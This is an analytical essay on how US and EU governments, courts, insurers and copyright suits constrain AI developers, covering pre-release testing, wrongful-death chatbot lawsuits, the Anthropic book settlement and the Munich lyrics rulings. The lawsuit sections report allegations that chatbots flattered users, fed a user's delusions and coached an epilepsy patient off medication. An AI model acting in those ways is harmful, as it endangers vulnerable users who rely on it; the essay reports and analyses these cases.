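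After the dispute, Anthropic promised to go further than its earlier practice. For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it promised designated officials expanded early access to both the model and its safeguards, with its own engineers working beside the government's testers. It also offered a large amount of computing power for government tests and said that rules like these should become law and apply equally to every frontier developer. A 30-day window is of little use to testers who can't run enough tests in it, so the computing power would help, but it also makes the government depend on the company it is checking.

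### Britain's place in the queue

Closer cooperation with Washington soon complicated testing by another government. Britain's AI Security Institute, set up in 2023, routinely examines advanced models before release, also on a voluntary basis. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, and called this its policy for every new frontier model.

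Anthropic had not given the British institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to some US organisations. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this in a letter to a parliamentary committee but said that his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. They had also helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch in June. The two cases suggest that the request changed existing practice, though they don't disprove the official's claim, since American testers may have gone first both times.

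A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government said it continued to work closely with the United States and the leading companies. It had few other options, because the institute depends on developers' consent and had no legal right to the model.

The episode probably harmed safety more than it harmed users. British testers can't stop a release, so their absence doesn't delay one, but a second team with different methods may catch problems the first team missed. By May, GovAI had found that American limits on foreign access seemed to be a bigger obstacle for Europeans than European law. The September request extended those limits from customers to an allied government.

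On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer stance on international safety work. The administration could drop the request as easily as it had made it because neither step required a published rule. On 9 October, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

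The task force has since begun setting dates for companies that signed the administration's AI accord. It met with six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety. They also said independent board committees would "aim" to review compliance with the accord by 31 January 2027.

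## Lawsuits over harm done by chatbots

The Commerce Department could make Anthropic switch off two models within hours because Congress had already given it the power. People harmed by a chatbot can likewise sue under long-standing negligence and product liability law without waiting for a legislature or a regulator, but they can't make the court move faster. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's death. Over the next two years, many other families and the attorneys general of at least ten states sued over harm to chatbot users. Most of these lawsuits named OpenAI. Garcia's case ended in a settlement, and the largest group of cases is still in its early stages.

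### What a plaintiff has to prove

American plaintiffs usually combine two kinds of claim. For negligence, they must show that the company owed users a duty of reasonable care, that it fell short, and that this caused harm. For strict product liability, they must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, however careful the company was. A defect can be in the design or a missing warning. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, make design and warning claims under both theories in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

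California courts can judge a product's design by two tests. The first is whether the product was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect, and the Raines rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The second is whether the design's risks outweigh its benefits, and a plaintiff who can point to a feasible safer design has a strong case under it.

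The parents of Bowen Wan, who had epilepsy and died in February, sued OpenAI on 27 October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT coached her to stop taking her medication. Their case relies partly on OpenAI's published Model Spec, which barred models from reproducing copyrighted text, whatever the user asked, but gave its guidance on medical advice a lower priority. The family's lawyers argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the limit that Wan needed, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. But a ban on all prescription advice would also affect people with harmless questions, and a jury would have to weigh that drawback.

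*The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that product law developed around physical goods and that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". Strict liability generally doesn't cover services, so developers can argue that it doesn't cover chatbots. They can also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online platforms from liability for what other people post. Section 230 looks like the weaker defence, because a chatbot composes its own answers.

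If a case gets past these defences, the plaintiff still has to prove causation. This is probably the hardest part in a suicide case, because suicide rarely has a single cause, and courts have traditionally treated it as an independent act that breaks the causal link between the defendant's conduct and the death. But the plaintiffs have unusually good evidence, because they may have every word of the conversation, while a family suing a carmaker has to reconstruct the accident.

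The company must also have been able to foresee the harm. OpenAI is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is weaker if the company had a warning. Families affected by the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI's systems flagged the attacker's account months earlier. According to their law firm, Edelson PC, about 12 employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm, but the company's leaders overruled them and nobody told the police.

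### Shavell's comparison of liability and regulation

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, asked when the threat of being sued makes companies more careful than safety rules do. His answer depends on four conditions:

- If a company knows more than officials do about the risks and the cost of reducing them, liability works better, because the company can choose the precautions itself.
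- If the harm could exceed everything the company owns, regulation works better, because the company can't lose more than its assets and will take too little care.
- If victims are unlikely to sue, because the harm is thinly spread, slow to appear or hard to trace, regulation works better.
- Running costs usually favour liability, because courts spend money only when something goes wrong, while regulators have to check everyone.

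Shavell concluded that most dangerous activities need both regulation and liability. Regulation sets a minimum standard and liability gives companies a reason to go beyond it, so he thought that following regulations should not by itself protect a company from a lawsuit.

Liability is fairly well suited to a case like a teenager's death after months of recorded conversation with ChatGPT. OpenAI knows far more about ChatGPT than any official does, the family has a strong reason to sue, and the company can afford to pay damages. Liability is much less suited to harm spread thinly over millions of users, and hardly suited at all to a catastrophe.

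Delay also weakens deterrence. Most of the cases against OpenAI concern GPT-4o, which it launched in May 2024, and the company may not learn what the launch cost until near the end of the decade.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after using the Character.AI app for about ten months. The app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters or characters that users invent. Garcia, his mother, sued the company behind the app, Character Technologies, on 22 October 2024. Her lawyers, Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law Project (2024), alleged strict liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices, among other claims. Garcia also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had employed both founders before and after they ran the company.

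In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment barred every claim and that the app was not a product. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the case proceed. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Conway decided only whether Garcia could win if she proved them.

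Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive information, but she was "not prepared to hold" that a language model's output is speech. The companies had compared chatbots with video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were alike. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's complaints about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for complaints about the ideas in it. On negligence, Conway found that releasing the app to the public had created a foreseeable risk that the company could control.

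Eric Goldman, a law professor, attacked nearly all of this on his blog in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He thinks words strung together are speech by definition, and that nobody can discuss the app's defects without discussing what its characters say. The second point is his strongest. Garcia can describe a missing age check without quoting a conversation, but her main complaint was that the characters acted too much like people, which they did through words.

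Conway also let the claims against Google go ahead, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app. She relied on allegations that Google contributed its own technology and tailored its cloud services to the app maker's needs, and wrote that copying technology Google had made public would not be enough. Goldman's worry that any company licensing a model could become strictly liable for whatever its customers built therefore seems to overread the ruling.

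Under another part of Conway's ruling on Google, a company that writes down its safety worries may be giving evidence to future plaintiffs, a side effect she didn't discuss. Google had refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot in 2021, citing its safety policies, and Conway accepted the internal research behind such concerns as plausible evidence that Google knew of the danger.

Defendants have no automatic right to appeal at this stage, as FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* explains, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. On 7 January 2026, less than 15 months after Garcia sued, the parties told the court that they had settled. The defendants settled four other cases at the same time, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* reports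 that the terms are secret and that the companies did not admit liability.

Garcia's lawyers had hoped the ruling would make Silicon Valley "pump the brakes", as Tech Justice Law put it in 2025. The settlement limits the ruling's legal effect, because other courts don't have to follow a trial judge's preliminary decision, and no court ever examined the company's evidence.

### Raine and the San Francisco cases

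The Raines sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, and seven more suits followed in California that November. Lawyers for those seven asked for one judge to handle all eight together. In their petition, they blame design choices common to the cases, including a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms and a tendency to agree with whatever the user feels. Five of the eight concern deaths, and two of the dead were minors, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

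OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of an 83-year-old woman killed by her son after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. They were probably concerned in part about delay, since the Raines had sued more than two months before the others and would now have to wait for them. On 3 February 2026, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court combined twelve cases and paused them all until a trial judge took over.

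On 4 August that judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The Raines had filed their complaint more than eleven months earlier. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits that it expects to be added to the group, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. Neither announcement gives a trial date.

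The litigation over social media suggests how long the remaining chatbot lawsuits could take. Federal courts combined the social media cases in 2022, and the first state trial was due to start on 27 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *California Cases to Watch in 2026*. In March a California jury awarded $6 million to a young woman who had used Instagram and YouTube as a child. On a similar schedule, the first verdict in the group of ChatGPT cases would come around 2029.

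The son's estate sued separately in federal court, and that case could finish sooner. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to pause or dismiss it in favour of the state case, but he refused on 13 April 2026, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026). He reasoned that a company may know that its chatbot could lead users to harm themselves without knowing that they might harm others, so the two cases could depend on different warnings. The two courts may therefore reach different conclusions about the same model.

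Courts can also act quickly when someone is in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who, she said, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a San Francisco judge ordered the company to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI had already suspended the account the day before she sued, so the order mainly prevented the company from restoring it.

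### The claim that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o

The allegation most relevant to release speed is that OpenAI cut GPT-4o's safety testing to about a week to launch ahead of Google. According to a press release by Tech Justice Law, the Raines' lawyers expect to show that the safety team objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, quit over it. Sutskever did leave the week of the launch, but he said publicly that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI.

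OpenAI told the Washington Post in 2024 that it had not cut corners, though it admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. In its November 2025 reply to the Raines, it denied causing their son's death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he had broken its terms of use.

Besides proving that the tests were short, the plaintiffs would have to persuade a jury that longer testing would have found the problem and that OpenAI would have fixed it. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The admission is strong evidence of a weakness because it was against the company's interest, but it doesn't clearly support the claim about the rushed week. If the tests looked mainly at short exchanges, another month of them might have missed the same weakness. The plaintiffs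 would do better to argue that OpenAI ran the wrong tests.

### Eight attorneys general

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages. The states accuse OpenAI of calling ChatGPT safe while knowing of its dangers, moving from one release to the next without enough testing, and collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa added a claim about the company's tests of autonomous agents.

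In December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to AI companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to demand stronger safeguards and more testing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Ten months later, eight sued without waiting for federal AI rules, according to Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*.

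These state suits avoid some of the difficulties that families face. The main claims rest on consumer protection law, so a state can focus on whether OpenAI misled the public and doesn't have to prove why a particular person died. A state can also act for people whose losses are too small to be worth a lawsuit, which partly addresses Shavell's third condition.

The eight states suing OpenAI want penalties, damages and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want courts to bar the company from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Report. Such an order could constrain OpenAI's releases far more than damages would. It also seems the least likely of the states' requests to be granted, because a state judge in a consumer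 case would have to decide what alignment means and whether a model is aligned.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri answered that no system is perfect and pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI added those safeguards after GPT-4o's launch, and the reply doesn't address the allegation about testing. The case against Meta suggests the states may have to wait years. Dozens of them sued over teenagers' use of its platforms in October 2023, and Meta settled in August 2026.

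### What the companies changed

Both companies changed their products while the suits were pending. The last column of the table gives the most likely main reason for each change.

| When | Change | What came shortly before | Most likely main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Character.AI's app loses its rating as suitable from age 12 | Google's $2.7 billion licensing deal | Unclear, but Garcia had not yet sued |
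| October 2024 | Character.AI adds suicide-prevention messages and tighter limits for minors | Garcia's suit, the same week | The suit and its press coverage |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines' suit in August | The suit |
| November 2025 | Character.AI ends open-ended chat for under-18s | A new California law on companion chatbots and a US Senate bill to ban them for minors | New and expected law |
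| January 2026 | OpenAI begins estimating users' ages | New state laws, the Raines' suit and OpenAI's plans for adult content | Law and commercial reasons together |
| February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Newer models and a dozen pending suits | Commercial reasons |

The case that the lawsuit was the main cause is strongest for OpenAI's parental controls. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post describing safeguards it hoped to improve. A week later the company promised parental controls within a month, and it met that deadline. It may have been working on them already, but the suit almost certainly affected the timing.

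Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors in late October 2025, more than a year after Garcia sued and five months after Conway's ruling. The company cited regulators' questions and news reports. Senators had introduced their bill the day before, and California's governor had signed the state's new law two weeks earlier. The lawsuits may still have contributed by influencing those lawmakers. Garcia (2025) told a Senate committee about her son's death that September and cited documents from her case in her written testimony. A suit can give legislators an identifiable victim and evidence long before a verdict.

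OpenAI's age checks are harder to explain. The company announced the plan on the day of that Senate hearing, which suggests it was responding to political pressure. But it also wanted to let adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT, and needed a way to keep children out of them.

Commercial reasons best explain the end of GPT-4o. OpenAI first removed it from ChatGPT in early August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and before the Raines sued, but brought it back for paying customers after complaints. When OpenAI announced the final removal on 29 January 2026, it said that very few people still chose the model. GPT-4o had lasted 21 months, longer than the 16 that OpenAI has planned for GPT-5. The lawsuits may have made the company less willing to give in to such complaints again.

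OpenAI now cites GPT-4o's retirement in its defence. *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Pusateri, commenting on Wan's death, said newer models are better at recognising when someone needs urgent care. A court order to fix GPT-4o would now achieve little, but the families can still win damages.

Companies sometimes hesitate to improve a product during a lawsuit because the change might look like an admission of fault. US federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later fixes to prove a defect. California has a similar rule, but its Supreme Court decided in 1974 that the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims, so the San Francisco plaintiffs may be able to show a jury what OpenAI changed. The court reasoned that a mass manufacturer would not leave a defect unfixed and risk many more lawsuits just to keep one piece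 of evidence out. The chatbot companies' behaviour supports that reasoning.

### Insurers

Liability can also affect a company before any verdict, because its insurer can change the terms when the policy is renewed, usually every year. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for harm from generative AI to general liability policies. Verisk, which drafts policy language for much of the industry, wrote the exclusion. The insurer WR Berkley proposed a broader exclusion for any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG also filed exclusions with regulators but said it had no plans to use them.

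These clauses mainly affect businesses that build on a model. A retailer whose insurance policy excludes its chatbot's mistakes has to bear the risk itself, drop the chatbot or ask the model's developer to cover the losses. If enough customers ask for this coverage, developers' contracts will cost them more.

Other insurers offer cover with conditions. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, ties its policies for AI agents to audits against its own safety standard. An insurer can revise such a standard at each renewal, far faster than the EU's technical committees work, but it has to know which precautions reduce claims, and there have been few court awards to learn from.

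The largest developers are difficult to insure. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of its sources said the figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Companies that insure themselves have a direct reason to avoid harm, but no insurer checks their precautions. No insurer is publicly known to have delayed a model's release.

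### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It replaces a 1985 directive under which lawyers argued for decades about whether software was a product. The new directive counts software as a product, including AI systems, whether people download them or use them online. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity.

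As under American strict liability, an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, and a company can't exclude its liability by contract. The most important changes concern proof:

- A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has made a plausible case. Many European courts have had only limited powers to do this.
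- If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The presumption about safety rules could give the AI Act a second means of enforcement. A person harmed by a high-risk system could use a breach of the Act to support a claim, without waiting for the Commission or a national authority to fine anyone. The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 also delays such claims.

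Chatbot cases may still run into the difficulty Conway faced. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product, and a developer will argue that its chatbot's answers are information. European courts will have to decide whether harmful advice comes from a defect in the software or from the content it produced. The directive also keeps a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states can remove that defence.

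Fast release cycles should bring products under the new rules quickly. The 1985 rules still apply to products already on the market, but the directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one, and a software update can count as a substantial modification. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before the new rules take effect. At OpenAI's 2026 pace, its next leading model would arrive early in 2027 and be covered by the new rules from its first day in Europe.

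## Copyright lawsuits over training data

In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books that its staff had downloaded in 2021 and 2022, before the company had a product to sell. The New York Times's case against OpenAI, filed in December 2023, still has no ruling on its main question.

### How Anthropic got its books

Judge William Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's copying of pirated books in his *Order on Fair Use* (2025). Early in 2021, soon after the company's founding, its co-founder Ben Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books. That June he downloaded at least five million copies from Library Genesis, a pirate site, and in July 2022 Anthropic downloaded at least two million more from another, Pirate Library Mirror. The company could have bought books, but its chief executive,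 Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog".

Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books "for legal reasons", though it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. Turvey emailed major publishers about licences that spring and then let the talks lapse. His team instead spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, often second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

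Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued in August 2024, more than three years after the first download.

### What the 2025 ruling allowed

Anthropic's defence was fair use, the rule in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the copier took and the effect on the market for the original. On 23 June 2025 Alsup gave a different answer for each kind of copy:

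- **Copies made for training** were fair use, because he found the purpose "exceedingly transformative".
- **Scans of printed books** were fair use, because Anthropic had replaced a paper copy it owned with a digital one and had not passed it on.
- **Pirated copies in a permanent library** were not. Anthropic kept them even after deciding never to train on them.

Alsup assumed that the models had memorised the books almost word for word, but his ruling on training depends on the plaintiffs, unusually, not alleging that Claude had ever given a user an infringing copy. Plaintiffs who can show copied output have a stronger case. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen other authors, who had offered no meaningful evidence that its models would flood the market for their books. Chhabria added that copying books for training will often be illegal, according to The Rio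 Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

### The settlement

Alsup left the piracy claims for a trial set for December 2025. Potential damages ran into the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. The parties settled in August and later agreed on a list of 482,460 books. US law usually sets damages at $750 to $150,000 per work, or roughly $360 million to $72 billion for that list. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement comes to about $3,000 a book before lawyers' fees and costs.

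| Date | Event | A leading Claude model at the time |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Anthropic downloads Library Genesis books | None public |
| July 2022 | It downloads Pirate Library Mirror books | None public |
| August 2024 | The authors sue | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| June 2025 | Alsup rules on fair use | Claude Opus 4 |
| October 2025 | Anthropic pays the first $300 million | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| July 2026 | The court gives final approval | Claude Fable 5 |
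| September 2027 | Latest date for the last payment | |

Anthropic had released eight versions of Claude by the day of the ruling, and it made its first payment more than four years after the Library Genesis download. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025), the last $450 million is due early if Anthropic raises at least $10 billion by listing its shares. The shares began trading in November 2026, so the company may have to pay it this month.

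Anthropic could easily afford the settlement. Three days before the parties filed the agreement, the company announced that it had raised $13 billion at a $183 billion valuation and that its revenue exceeded $5 billion a year. The settlement was about 12% of the money raised, less than 1% of the valuation and under four months' revenue.

Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* reports that Anthropic must also destroy the files it took from the two pirate libraries, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. Anthropic doesn't have to delete any models. One objector asked for that, but Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, held that the request went beyond the settlement. Her ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), quotes Anthropic's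 assurance that neither library was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. Alsup had found that Anthropic did train models on parts of both. Both statements can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially, but the assurance does not mention Books3.

Anthropic's copyright settlement with authors covers only conduct up to 25 August 2025 and gives the company no licence for future training. The owners of 1,802 works opted out, and some have filed their own suits. Music publishers are separately seeking $3 billion, according to Thubron in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*.

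### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The Times case is larger and slower. Hendrix (2026) explains in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that a dozen similar suits joined it in April 2025 before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Stein to rule without a trial that training on news articles is fair use. He admitted 56 briefs from outside groups on 6 November but has not yet ruled. Meanwhile, OpenAI has gone from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra.

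The news publishers are suing OpenAI over 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At $750 per work, damages would be $8.1 billion. But US law counts the parts of a compilation as one work, so OpenAI can argue for far less.

OpenAI argues that its models learn from articles without storing them. An expert witness OpenAI chose found 24 word-for-word outputs in 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That rate is tiny, but it would mean about 1,200 such outputs per billion chats.

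The publishers' better evidence is about the market. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* describes internal documents in which Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products are "largely substitutive, period". Microsoft found that users of its Copilot chatbot clicked through to the Times's and Daily News's sites 83% to 93% less often than users of its ordinary search engine. This evidence bears on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work, though it is more relevant to chatbots that summarise today's news than to training.

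The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argues in its own brief that the training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not. If Stein agreed, OpenAI would owe nothing for the training but would have to change a current product. The US Justice Department has backed OpenAI on training, but its view does not bind him.

In May 2025, a magistrate judge in the case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, and the order stayed in force until September. Courts can issue orders about evidence within days, even when they need years to decide the case itself.

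Two appeal rulings this autumn have somewhat weakened OpenAI's legal position. On 29 September the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia, held that the start-up ROSS Intelligence had not made fair use of 2,243 summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, when it trained a search tool. The judges counted lost licensing income as harm but distinguished ROSS's tool from models that write new text. The ruling does not bind Stein, the judge in OpenAI's case.

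He does have to follow the Second Circuit, which on 4 December revived two media companies' claims that OpenAI removed copyright information, such as authors' names, from articles it used for training (Weld, 2026, *2nd Circ. Reopens Publishers' Copyright Suit Against OpenAI*). The decision doesn't settle fair use, but it could help small publishers that never registered their articles, because this kind of claim generally doesn't require a registered copyright.

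### Munich and the song lyrics

A German court ruled sooner. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued OpenAI in Munich in November 2024 over the lyrics of nine songs and won on 11 November 2025. ChatGPT had reproduced long passages almost unchanged in response to simple requests for the lyrics, according to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*. The judges concluded that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained copies of the lyrics, even if only as numerical probabilities. EU law lets companies copy works to analyse them for patterns, but the court held that this exception does not cover lasting copies inside a model.

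OpenAI has appealed the Munich judgment. Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI says the court misunderstood how models work, arguing that they learn statistical relationships and don't store retrievable copies. The High Court in London had accepted a similar account of the image generator Stable Diffusion a week before the Munich judgment.

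The same Munich court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, a music-generation company. It applied US law to training done in America and rejected the fair use defence. It distinguished Alsup's ruling because Suno's outputs recognisably copied the songs. One song took 176 identical prompts to reproduce and another took four, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case*. The judgment can be appealed.

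### Why courts rarely withdraw a model

US copyright law lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies, and The New York Times asked in its 2023 complaint for the destruction of every GPT model containing its work. But a judge can order this only in a final judgment, and few of these cases get that far. To win an injunction, a plaintiff must also show that money would not be enough, that the balance of hardship favours an injunction and that the public interest would not suffer.

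Evidence that AI companies buy licences helps publishers argue against fair use, because it shows the market they are losing. But it also suggests that money would compensate them, which weakens their case for an injunction.

In an interim ruling, the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI's request to restrain OpenAI. The Decoder's *Delhi High Court hands OpenAI a win* reports that the judge found no proven word-for-word copying and no economic harm, and gave weight to the public benefit of language models.

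A developer can't reliably remove one book from a trained model, so complying with a withdrawal order would probably mean training a replacement on different data. The harm to the developer would depend on which models the order covered. OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT before the Munich court ruled on it, and removed GPT-4o three months after the ruling. An order covering only those two models would now do OpenAI little harm, but one that also covered later models trained on the same data could take its current products off the market.

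The Suno judgment comes closest to such an order. It bars the company from offering, in Germany, a model that contains the six works at issue, with fines of up to €250,000 per breach, and from storing the works in the model. An output filter might prevent users from seeing copies, but it would not remove the works that the court says are stored in the model.

Suno did withdraw its models, though under a contract. *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 9 September 2026 Suno gave subscribers version 6 and retired every earlier model, as it had agreed when it settled Warner Music's suit in November 2025. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026) reported that Suno trained the new models from scratch on licensed music and on data about which songs users preferred.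 The Munich judgment may have added urgency, but Suno had made the promise eight months before it. Suno retired the old models a little over two years after the record companies sued in June 2024.

### What developers changed

The evidence of legal pressure is strongest for buying and scanning books, because it comes from Anthropic's internal records. Anthropic began buying books after authors had sued OpenAI and Meta but before anyone had sued it over books, so it appears to have been complying in anticipation of a lawsuit. The 2025 ruling then made the method attractive to other companies. A used paperback costs a few dollars, while the settlement cost $3,000 for each pirated book.

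**Licensing.** Lawsuits led directly to licences in music, where Suno and its rival Udio signed them as they settled. The link is weaker in news, since OpenAI made its deals with the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer before the Times sued. A news licence can also buy fresh articles to show users, which a developer might want even if training were free. David Buttle, who runs a publishers' licensing coalition, told Digiday that OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Perplexity and Mistral had all signed such deals. For books, Alsup's ruling may have reduced demand for licences, because a developer can now buy a copy instead.

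Copyright lawsuits may discourage AI companies from disclosing their training data, since plaintiffs can't easily sue over a dataset nobody has named. Meta named the Books3 dataset in its February 2023 paper on its first Llama model, and authors cited that paper when they sued in July. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published later that month, mentioned only publicly available sources. The timing suggests that the lawsuit may have influenced Meta, but OpenAI had already withheld GPT-4's data sources in March, citing competition and safety. Neither company has publicly attributed its secrecy to lawsuits.

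Publishers changed their approach to crawling more visibly than developers did. In August 2023 OpenAI explained how websites could block its crawler, and many news sites did. Researchers at the Data Provenance Initiative found in 2024 that more than a quarter of the most important, actively maintained sources in one widely used training dataset had become off limits within about a year. Lawsuits have since given publishers another reason to block crawlers. OpenAI argues that sites that did not opt out gave it an implied licence to read their pages, and the Munich court treated a crawler ban on YouTube as a valid refusal under EU law.

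### Whether a lawsuit delayed a release

No public evidence shows that a copyright suit delayed a frontier model's release or training run. OpenAI kept launching models during the Times case, and Anthropic did the same during Bartz. GovAI's study of late European releases found that data protection was the main legal barrier. A developer could have delayed a model without saying so, but it would have gained little, since holding back a finished model does not undo the copying. Google came close to delaying a model over copyright in January 2023, when it declined to release its music generator MusicLM, citing several concerns that included the risk of misappropriating creative work. It opened the tool to the public four months later.

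Smaller companies are less able to afford long lawsuits. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, sued ROSS in May 2020. ROSS shut down in January 2021, saying the suit had left it without the money to continue. The appeals court ruled on ROSS's training data more than five years later.

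## Limits on scaling: compute thresholds and power permits

Copyright suits are not known to have delayed any frontier training run, but two other slow instruments depend directly on a run's size. EU, Californian and New York laws set compute thresholds, and data centres need permission to draw or generate power. A data centre needs a grid connection, an air permit for most large on-site generators, and usually the consent of local officials.

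Developers that pass the compute thresholds, 10^25 operations in the EU and 10^26 in California and New York, have to test and document more, but they may still train models of any size. Power permits can limit training, because a data centre can't train anything without power.

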